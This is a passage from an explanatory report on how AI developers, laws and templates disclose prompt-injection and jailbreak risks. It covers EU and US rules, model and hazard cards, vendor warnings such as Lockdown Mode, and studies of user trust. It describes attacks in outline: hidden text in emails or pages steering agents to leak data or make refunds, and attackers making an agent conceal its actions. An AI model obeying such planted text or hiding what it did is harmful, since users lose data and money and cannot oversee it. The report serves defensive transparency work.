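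CAISI had no commercial stake in the outcome, but it belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. The results therefore need support from other sources. Gray Swan's competition provides some, since openly available models, including DeepSeek V3.1, were generally easier to attack there than the Claude and GPT models. It is only partly independent, because CAISI staff also worked on it. CAISI's evaluation covered only the models, not any safeguards a company might add.

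Private testers can also examine a product without an invitation, by using it as a customer would. VentureBeat cites an evaluation of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, which sells software for testing AI systems. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% when the attack continued over several turns. OpenAI's card for the model had no comparable figures. OpenAI did not choose this test, but Promptfoo benefits from alarming results, so its figures need the same checks as the developer's.

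## What laws, standards and templates require the documentation to say

Developers and outside testers voluntarily released most of the published figures on prompt injection and jailbreaks. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to tell ordinary users how often attacks on its product succeed. Several laws do require information about security or misuse, but most of it goes to regulators, deployers or firms that build on a model.

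The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of them through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The fourth column of the table shows whether each duty requires a figure on resistance to attack.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it covers about attacks or misuse | Figure required? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
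| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Tested robustness and cybersecurity; foreseeable misuse | Probably not | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Firms that build a general-purpose model into their own systems | The model's limitations in general | No | In force |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Regulators, on request | Evaluation results; adversarial testing of the most capable models | Results, but no set measure | In force |
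| AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact with an AI system | Nothing | No | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Annex II | Everyone who uses the product | Circumstances that may create significant security risks | No | From December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | The public and the state | Catastrophic risks | No set measure | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public and the state | Much the same as in California | No set measure | From January 1, 2027 |
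| UK code of practice and ETSI standard | Operators and end-users | Limitations and ways the system may fail | No | Voluntary |

### Instructions for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest documentation rules apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas concerned. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must supply deployers with instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an official copy of the amended text, the instructions must include:

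- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, with any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- the measures for human oversight
- the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates
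- where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs

It is debatable whether the second item requires an attack success rate. The words "level" and "tested" suggest a measurement, and "high" alone is hardly a level. But Article 13 mentions metrics only for accuracy, and the European Commission's *Article 15*, which contains the underlying security requirements, obliges providers to declare levels and metrics only for accuracy. A provider could therefore probably comply by describing its security tests and their results in words, so a deployer that wants a figure should ask for one in the contract.

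Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without setting a threshold. It separates ordinary faults from attacks, but machine learning researchers often use "robustness" for both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly because of an attack or because its input data differ from its training data. A statement that a system is "robust" may therefore mean only that it handles ordinary problems such as blurred scans and spelling mistakes.

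Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". This describes prompt injection well, although the article doesn't name it. It fits jailbreaks less well, since an employee who jailbreaks the company's own system is an authorised user. Article 13's clause on foreseeable misuse partly covers such cases. If a recruiter could get a screening tool to rank candidates by ethnicity, the provider would have to warn the employer, because the ranking would violate a fundamental right. The provider would probably not have to warn about a jailbreak that only exposed its own confidential instructions.

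None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for stand-alone systems was August 2026. It was pushed back partly because CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies drafting the technical standards, had missed their August 2025 deadline. The Commission argued that companies need the standards to know what to do, and authorities need them to know what to check.

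Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. An employer that buys a screening tool in 2026 may therefore never be entitled to the instructions if the tool stays much the same. It isn't obvious whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

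### What model developers owe to the firms that build on them

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, took effect in August 2025, and the authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. If a software firm builds a customer-service agent on the model and sells it to a shop, the developer is required to give the documentation to the software firm, but not to the shop or its customers.

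The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the documentation's minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, licence and input formats, the technical means needed to integrate it, and information about its training data. The list does not mention jailbreaks, prompt injection or safeguards. Article 53 adds a general requirement that the documentation give companies integrating the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. A known tendency to follow planted instructions is surely a limitation, but a developer could mention it in one sentence without giving any test results.

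*Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, to document their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, to describe in detail how they organised adversarial testing. Developers provide this documentation on request to the EU's AI Office or a national authority, which must keep it confidential. A regulator may therefore know how a model failed under attack while a company building on the model does not.

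Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but it does not close this gap. Its transparency chapter concerns the general information in Annex XI and the list in Annex XII, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Developers of openly available models often don't have to provide either set of documents. Article 53 exempts them if the model's licence allows free use and modification and its parameters are public, unless the model has systemic risk. As a result, companies that use smaller open models get the least information, even though these models were generally easier to attack in Gray Swan's competition.

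The Digital Omnibus includes one stronger duty, which applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose. The original provider must then tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. This duty is also postponed, and the original provider can avoid it by clearly stating that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. A buyer should look for such a clause before planning a new use.

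### What ordinary users receive

A person who uses a browser assistant at home is not a deployer under the AI Act, because the definition, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, excludes personal, non-professional use. The assistant's provider would therefore not owe this person the instructions required by Article 13, even if the assistant were high-risk.

The AI Act mainly guarantees that ordinary users are told when they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission, providers must design chatbots and AI agents so that people know this. The notice can make someone more cautious, but it doesn't indicate that a web page could cause the agent to act against its user.

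Similarly, deployers will have to tell people affected by a high-risk system that it plays a part in decisions about them, but not that it has known weaknesses. For example, if text planted in one applicant's CV can mislead a screening tool, the employer should learn this from the instructions, but the other applicants have no right to be told.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of what staff know and how the company uses the system. A firm could meet this duty partly by teaching staff about planted instructions, though the law doesn't prescribe that topic. Since July, the law has stated expressly that employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

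The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its Annex II lists the information that must accompany each product. Manufacturers must give users a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, a description of the product's security properties, and the date when security support ends. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. For an email assistant, these should include hostile text in incoming mail, though the manufacturer doesn't have to state how often such attacks succeed.

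Most of the act, as adopted, applies from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities and inform affected users since September 11, 2026. The act covers cloud services only where a product needs them to function. An installed assistant would therefore normally fall under it, while a chatbot available only on a website may not.

The act also requires manufacturers to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Any agent that reads text from strangers would struggle to meet this requirement if it were taken literally, because participants in Gray Swan's competition broke all 13 models they attacked. But manufacturers apply the requirement based on a risk assessment, so people can disagree about what counts as exploitable. A high-risk AI system that meets the act's essential security requirements also counts as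 meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

The UK relies on a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025. It contains 13 principles covering the whole life of a system. Under the code, developers should document security-relevant information, such as the system's limits, safeguards and possible failures, and share test findings with the organisations that operate it. Operators should give end-users accessible guidance on appropriate use, including limitations and possible failures, and tell them about security updates. End-users include employees and consumers, so the code gives them more information than the AI Act does.

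ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both documents distinguish "shall" provisions from "should" provisions, and an organisation that claims to follow the standard has to meet the "shall" provisions. A buyer can require this in a contract. The standard sets no minimum level of resistance to attack, and it is separate from the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act.

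### Public reports on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers of the most powerful models. The California State Assembly described the bill as a very light-touch approach centred on transparency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers must also report certain safety incidents.

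Latham & Watkins, another law firm, summarises the main disclosures. Developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also release transparency reports covering a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, third-party evaluations and protective measures. In addition, they must send the state summaries of their internal assessments. The statute requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to include the risk assessments in their public reports.

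These reports are public, but the law doesn't require them to cover the risks most users face. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A universal jailbreak that gave expert help with biological weapons would be relevant, but a web page that made a browser assistant forward someone's tax documents would not, even if the attack nearly always worked. The prompt injection figures in system cards are therefore largely voluntary under this law.

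California's SB 53 mostly excludes smaller developers. In its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that these developers' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require additional legislation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Polk, it has two tiers of obligations, and the heavier tier requires large developers to publish their risk frameworks and follow them. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department may specify the disclosures in more detail. Users do not yet have a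 New York report to rely on.

### Why model cards rarely cover security

Where the law doesn't specify the contents, developers often follow a template. The best known is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. None of these sections is dedicated to security. A developer might mention an attack among the risks under ethical considerations, but the template doesn't specifically require it.

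Puhlfürß and colleagues compared model cards with guidelines. They searched five databases, identified 83 relevant papers and drew five at random from each database. They added the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI, for a total of 26 guidelines. They then analysed three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards, and ten cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Five of these cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models that were popular in early 2025.

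The researchers read this material in three rounds and sorted its contents into 43 requirements. Sixteen of the 26 guidelines required an explanation of the measures against external threats. None of the ten cards included one, though all ten contained information about the quality of the training or evaluation. Only one guideline required developers to state how long they would maintain the model's safety and security, although a user needs to know this before relying on a model for years.

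Even if the ten cards were a random sample of similar cards, finding no security measures in any of them would be compatible with up to about 26% of such cards including them. Some omissions may also be reasonable. One card described a speech transcription model and another a model that classifies the sentiment of short texts, and neither model can take actions such as forwarding an email or issuing a refund. The study covered openly shared models, so it doesn't describe the long system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. It is most relevant to a firm that downloads a model and has little other documentation.

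Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes a tenth section for model cards, with five parts:

- **Risk analysis:** how sensitive the data is, how widely people will use the model, who has access, and what an attacker could gain
- **Training and evaluation data:** where the data came from, and whether the developer cleaned it or trained the model on examples of attacks
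- **Model security:** protections applied to the model itself, and whether it carries a watermark that proves its origin
- **Protection against theft and inference attacks:** limits on the number of queries, monitoring of users' behaviour, login requirements and secure storage. An inference attack uses a model's answers to learn about its training data.
- **Security testing:** whether anyone has tested the model's security, and the results

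Appel also adds four questions to datasheets, a similar template for datasets that Timnit Gebru and colleagues developed. The questions are whether the dataset's purpose makes it a more likely target, whether its creators took measures against attacks when processing it, whether there is a list of known successful attacks and malicious access, and whether it will receive security updates.

This section would be a clear improvement on an empty page, but it suits older kinds of attack better than attacks on agents. It has no entry for prompt injection or jailbreaks, and the part on testing doesn't require details of the attacker, the number of attempts or the attack surface. A developer could write "penetration testing completed, no critical findings" and leave a buyer unable to judge the result. The scope statement that any test needs would also have to go in the part on testing.

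Appel acknowledges that the section might help attackers, that developers may lack the information to complete it correctly, and that many may ignore it. Appel cites a large study of model cards in which fewer than one in five had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. Nobody had tested whether the new section makes systems more secure. Appel suggests that organisations document some systems with it and others without, attack both groups in the same way and compare how often the attacks succeed.

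### Cards that record fixed hazards

Model cards also omit the product around the model and usually describe the model at a single point in time. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card to address both problems. Its authors, who work at the software company Red Hat, borrowed from the way software companies track security flaws.

| Part of the card | Fields |
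|---|---|
| System blueprint | Architecture and data flows; models used, with versions and the origin of their data; intent and scope |
| Proactive hazard analysis | Hazards found before release; the probability of each for a given input; the safeguards against each |
| Incident response and remediation | Security flaws and safety hazards fixed in this version, with their identifiers |
| Optional components | Software that runs the model; agent architecture; hosting platform; open-source components |

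Security flaws in software already have public identifiers, called CVE numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a similar identifier for safety hazards, made up of the letters ASH, a year and a number. Until a central body exists, each developer would assign its own identifiers. The researchers admit that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion about which products a hazard affects.

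Their example is a health chatbot whose users get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer labels the hazard ASH-2025-0142, makes a separate safety check more sensitive to such questions and adds a line to the chatbot's system prompt. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card. The new entry records the type of change, the hazard, a summary of the fix, the affected components and a link to an internal incident report.

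A deployer would learn from this entry that the weakness existed and that the developer had responded, and few current cards include this information. But the entry doesn't include a test of the fix, so the deployer can't tell whether the trick now works rarely or nearly as often as before. The probability field has a related problem, since an attack has no fixed chance of success. Both fields would be more useful with the result of a repeated test and a description of the attacker.

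Because software can read the card, an organisation could automatically block any system whose card lacks a security contact or lists a hazard without the status of its fix. This would catch missing entries, but not false or vague ones. The developer would generate much of the card automatically with each new version, which should make it easier to keep up to date.

### A worked example

Suppose an online furniture shop in Germany buys a customer-service agent from a software firm. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can refund up to €50. The firm built it on a general-purpose model and so should have received the documentation described in Annex XII.

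This agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop probably won't be entitled to instructions under Article 13, even after December 2027. The agent would probably be high-risk if the shop also used it to decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Article 13 is still a useful checklist for a contract. So is the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what providers of high-risk systems must put in the technical file they keep for the authorities, including the system's version and its connections to other software.

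The entries below are for the shop's staff, except for the last one, which customers see. All names and figures are invented.

| Field | Good entry | Poor entry | Duty or template it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and contact | Kessler Software; report security flaws to the address below, monitored daily | Contact your sales representative | Article 13; Cyber Resilience Act |
| Version | Agent 2.4, October 2026; names the main model and the older model that answers if the main one is unavailable | Powered by the latest AI | Annex IV; model card; Sidhpurwala and colleagues' blueprint |
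| Intended purpose | Answers questions about orders and refunds up to €50; not for credit decisions | Handles all your customer needs | Article 13; model card |
| Access | Reads incoming email and order records; can write only to the address on the order | Integrates seamlessly with your systems | Annex IV; Sidhpurwala and colleagues' blueprint |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Outside testers adapted hostile emails to version 2.4 with all safeguards on. They caused a wrong refund or a data leak in 3 of 60 scenarios, with 20 attempts at each (95% interval: about 1% to 14%) | Blocks 99% of attacks | Articles 13 and 15; Appel's security testing |
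| Misuse by customers | Customers may pose as someone else. In 40 hours, testers never exceeded the €50 limit but twice obtained another customer's delivery date | Users must not misuse the agent | Article 13; Cyber Resilience Act |
| Conditions that weaken protection | Attachments and languages other than German and English are untested; keep attachments switched off | Results may vary | Article 13; UK code |
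| Human oversight | An employee approves refunds above €50 and every change of bank details | Human in the loop | Article 13 |
| Logs | Each refund is stored for 12 months with the email that led to it; instructions for searching are attached | Full audit trail | Article 13 |
| Fixed hazards | ASH-2026-0007: hidden text in order notes triggered refunds. Fixed in version 2.4; none of 200 repeat attempts succeeded | Various security improvements | Sidhpurwala and colleagues' remediation record |
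| Support | Automatic security updates until December 31, 2031 | Regularly updated | Article 13; Cyber Resilience Act; UK code |
| Notice to customers | You are writing to an AI system. Ask for a person at any time | Hi, I'm Anna from the service team! | Article 50 |

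## Telling people about the risk inside the product

The furniture shop's sheet is useful because somebody has to read it as part of their job. A person who installs a browser assistant at home has no such sheet and is unlikely to open a system card, so the essentials have to fit into a few sentences on the screen where they give the assistant access to email or files. The company has to decide when to show these sentences, which feature, danger and data to name, whether to give a figure, and what to offer besides "accept" and "cancel".

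### OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels

In February 2026, OpenAI began putting the same "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, its browser ChatGPT Atlas and its coding assistant Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that some features that use a network create risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. The most common of these risks is prompt injection, according to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*. OpenAI applies the label based on its judgement about a type of access, and it gives no attack success rate above which a feature is labelled.

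OpenAI's own example is Codex, which a developer can give internet access so that it can look up documentation. The settings screen for this access shows the label and explains what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. On the same screen, the developer can list the domains that Codex may visit, so they can act on the warning immediately, for instance by allowing one documentation site instead of the whole web. The warning is also well timed, because the developer doesn't yet depend on the feature.

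The label "elevated risk" is much less helpful without the explanation, because users can't tell from it what the danger is, what data is at stake, or what the risk is higher than. The details are often behind a "Learn more" link, which many people will not click. Labeling only a few features may also make the others look safe, even though a file uploaded to ChatGPT can contain planted instructions too.

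OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that better security has sufficiently reduced the risk for general use, but it gives no test or threshold for this decision. When a label disappears, users can't tell whether attacks have become rarer or OpenAI has become more willing to accept them. A dated note with the attack success rates before and after the change would solve this.

The label also has a contractual meaning, which the February announcement doesn't mention. According to the help page, OpenAI offers labelled features as optional early access, not covered by the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. The page says users should turn them on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. A firm may have chosen ChatGPT partly because of the standard warranties, so its administrator should check the contract before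 letting employees use a labelled feature.

### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on the same day as the labels. The setting blocks most of the ways planted instructions could send data out. It uses fixed rules, so the protection does not depend on a model detecting the attack. OpenAI first offered it on plans for large organisations, schools and healthcare, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes its effects.

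| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only; results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing window | Users cannot let it access the network |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off; ChatGPT can still use files that the user uploads |
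| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Codex | Network access unchanged |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |

Even in Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can encounter planted instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file, and they can make its answer wrong. If the office worker's assistant had a similar setting, the private messages would probably stay in the mailbox, but the summary could still present a fraudulent email as urgent. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all data leaks, because an enabled app, an unexpected combination of features or a new technique may still expose data.

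Lockdown Mode does not cover everything that OpenAI labels as elevated risk. It has no effect on internet access in Codex, which is OpenAI's standard example of elevated risk. A developer who turns on Lockdown Mode because of the label would have to restrict Codex separately.

In managed workspaces, OpenAI asks administrators to consider who could see the result of each action an app can take. If an assistant can edit a document that outsiders can read, an attacker could make it write confidential data there. OpenAI recommends against such write actions and treats reading from a trusted app as less risky. But an attacker could still use another app to steal data that the assistant reads from a trusted one.

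OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode only for people and organisations with sensitive data, and it has changed how it describes the danger. The Context's *OpenAI Ships Lockdown Mode* (2026) quotes the company's statement in June that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". The help page's answer to the same question now calls it a known security risk when an AI system processes untrusted content, but no longer indicates how serious the risk is.

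Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its rules don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, argued that the loss of features is worthwhile for people whose identity or work puts them at higher risk. These positions are compatible, but an ordinary user could easily take "not meant for everyone" to mean that the default is safe.

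### Microsoft's warning for Windows agents

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows setting that gives AI agents their own account and workspace on a computer. The setting is off by default, and in December 2025 it was available only as a preview for testers. Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions, which may lead to stolen data or installed malware. This warning is much more concrete than "elevated risk", although Microsoft's technical name for the attack, "cross-prompt injection (XPIA)", will not help most readers.

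Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reports that, at launch, Microsoft told people to enable the feature only "if you understand the security implications". In the December version, Microsoft recommends reading the information and understanding the implications. Both versions rely on people to judge whether they understand a danger that security specialists have not eliminated.

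Only an administrator can turn the setting on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. A parent could accept the warning on behalf of a teenager who never sees it. Newer preview versions partly fix this by requesting consent again when an agent tries to open files in six personal folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. The user can always allow access, decide each time or never allow it. This request is better timed than the first warning because it appears when particular data is at stake. But the choice applies to all six folders together, so someone who wants the agent to sort holiday photos can't use it to keep the tax returns in Documents private.

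### Anthropic's guidance for browser and desktop agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed guidance of the three companies. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which covers its browser agent, gives the example of an email with invisible text that tells Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, which covers its desktop agent, explains that the possible damage depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do. A non-specialist can apply this rule without knowing how the attack works. Dartmouth College based its advice on the same rule in *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*. Deployers are well placed to write such advice because they know which of their files and systems are sensitive.

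Anthropic compared prompt injection to phishing when it announced the browser pilot in 2025. The comparison is a quick way to explain that strangers send deceptive messages, but it can mislead, because in prompt injection the attacker has to fool the assistant rather than the person. Someone who might notice something odd in a phishing message may see nothing during a prompt injection.

Some of Anthropic's safety advice is hard to reconcile with the uses it advertises. The company strongly advises against using the browser agent for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data and websites that contain other people's personal information. Yet *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the 2026 launch announcement, promotes the agent for internal dashboards and vendor portals, using the employee's existing logins. An employee who strictly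 followed the advice could hardly use the agent for such work, since most internal systems contain company data or personal information. A warning that rules out the advertised use is easy to ignore, and people who ignore it will have trouble telling which part mattered most.

The launch also changed how often users must approve the agent's actions. Previously they had to approve every one. Now a classifier approves those it rates as safe, unless the user switches this off. People who see the same question dozens of times a day may start to click "yes" without reading, so asking less often could lead them to answer the important questions more carefully. However, it also makes users rely more on a safeguard they cannot inspect. For desktop work, Anthropic recommends manual approval when a task involves sensitive files or accounts, a new tool or website, or a mistake that would be hard to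 undo.

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that nothing isolates Claude from the user's applications when it operates the screen directly. Claude asks before using each application and cannot use some, such as trading platforms, by default. But if it clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in a browser that the user never approved. A user who approved one application might reasonably assume that Claude couldn't reach the others, so the permission prompt itself should mention that it might.

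### Informing a choice or moving responsibility

All three companies ask users to accept some responsibility for a risk that the companies have not eliminated.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the warning or question appears | Next to the setting | At the setting, and again when an agent wants files | Mostly in help articles; permission prompts in the product |
| Danger named | In the explanation, not in the label | Stolen data, malware | Stolen data, unwanted payments, with examples |
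| Figure given to users | None | None | Below 0.08% for one model |
| Safer option | Limit websites; Lockdown Mode | Leave the setting off; refuse access to files | Approve actions manually; limit folders, websites and applications |
| What the user takes on | Features outside the standard warranties | Understanding the security implications | Responsibility for all of Claude's actions on the user's behalf |

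There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to users, because only they know whether a folder contains recipes or medical records and how much they value the convenience. A company that waited for perfect protection could not offer these features. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) credited Anthropic with being honest that it can't guarantee to stop future attacks. Willison (2025) had also praised how much space Anthropic gave to security when it announced the browser pilot, although he strongly expected that nobody could build such an agent safely.

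Users can take responsibility only for risks they can control. Anthropic advises them to monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. Willison called this advice unfair to people who are not programmers. The current guidance gives concrete signs, such as Claude opening files or websites that the user didn't mention. These help only if the signs are visible and the user is watching, but attackers in Gray Swan's competition usually had to make the agent hide what it had done. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could act on planted instructions before the user notices, and that nobody is watching when scheduled tasks run.

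*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that even attentive people miss such problems. In this study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that worked correctly, failed visibly or made hidden mistakes. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and what they reported. Participants who missed the hidden mistakes were often highly confident. Some made only general checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. The sample was small and the mistakes were not attacks, but an attacker has a reason to make the result look normal.

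Anthropic's guidance also holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and access to data. It is unclear whether this includes a payment that an attacker caused Claude to make, since the user didn't ask for it but Claude used the user's permissions. If Anthropic means to include such cases, it should say so next to the permission and not at the end of a help article.

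A warning informs a choice if it comes with something an ordinary person can do to reduce the risk. OpenAI's list of allowed websites, Microsoft's option to refuse access to files and Anthropic's advice to set up a separate working folder all meet this standard. Telling people to understand the implications or watch for suspicious behaviour mostly moves responsibility to them.

### Whether to give a figure

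Anthropic is the only one of the three to give users an attack success rate, and its example shows the difficulties of doing so. According to its browser guidance, the current configuration reduces the rate to less than 0.08% in internal tests that combine attack techniques known to work. The figure comes from Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. It also isn't clear whether the figure is a percentage of attempts or of scenarios.

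The 0.08% figure matches one success in 1,290 attempts, or 0.078%, in Anthropic's July browser test. If it comes from that test, counting scenarios instead of attempts would give one broken scenario out of 129, or 0.78%, ten times as high. The match could be a coincidence, but a user who sees only "0.08%" can't tell whether it is.

Many readers would also read 0.08% as the chance that something bad will happen to them, but it applies only once the agent has encountered an attack. In the launch announcement, Anthropic explains who wrote the attacks and which safeguards were on. It also reports that 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 with all safeguards on. That context would not fit in a short warning.

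For a person at home, it is better to say in words that some attacks still get through, and to put the figure behind a link with its date, model and test conditions. A firm's administrator may be choosing between configurations, so for them the figure belongs on the settings screen. If a warning does include a figure, research summarised in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving it as a frequency, because people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

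### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Most experiments on AI labels ask people how much they trust a system. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 people. Participants judged hypothetical uses of AI, from music recommendations to medical diagnosis, with and without an existing certification label. The label increased their trust and their stated willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high.

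By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found in a preregistered online study that trust seals generally had no effect, although trust did increase among participants who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. The studies' different designs may explain part of the disagreement. Scharowski and colleagues' participants judged AI both with and without a label, which may have drawn their attention to the label.

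Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and decide how much an adviser should invest for them. Each group's adviser was either an AI system without a quality mark, a certified AI system, an AI system with a mathematical proof that it respected clients' preferences, or a certified human. The quality marks had almost no effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the proof (€65,000 compared with €50,000), but the researchers treat this difference as descriptive only. According to the abstract, participants had €10,000 to invest, so at least one of these amounts must be wrong. Learning that an investment had succeeded or failed changed people's trust much more than any quality mark did.

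OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified But Imperfect*, describes an experiment that Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues published in April 2026, in which 644 participants worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. According to the summary, certification initially made participants more trusting and less vigilant, but these effects faded after they had used the system. Experience can correct false trust in a system's accuracy because people see its mistakes. It is much less likely to correct false trust in a system's security, because months without an attack look the same whether the system is secure or not. People also usually grant a system access before they have any experience with it.

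Warnings have been tested less often than certificates, and the largest recent experiment concerns flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement could also harm their relationships and well-being.

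The notice that the chatbot was AI, the main thing the EU's AI Act guarantees to ordinary users, had no detectable effect. The two more explicit warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change how people see an AI without reducing its influence, which may give a false sense of protection. However, the warnings may have a small influence that the experiment could not detect. The strongest warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, but only the first result was statistically significant. The data are also compatible with an effect of up to 0.20 on that belief, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the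 smallest effect of interest. The experiment also measured what people said they would do about the conflict, not whether they later apologised.

None of these experiments showed a prompt injection warning to people deciding whether to connect their own mailbox. The evidence gives reason to doubt that a warning alone will protect them, but we can't tell from it how many would choose a safer setting if the warning offered one.

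### Why a badge can raise trust without justifying it

In 2022, Q. Vera Liao and S. Shyam Sundar proposed an account of trust in AI that helps explain the effect of badges. As Scharowski and colleagues summarise it, people cannot observe directly whether an AI system is trustworthy, so they judge it from cues, such as a certificate or an explanation, using rules of thumb. For a certificate, the rule might be "an expert has checked this, so it is safe". Such rules save time and often work, and few people could do the check themselves.

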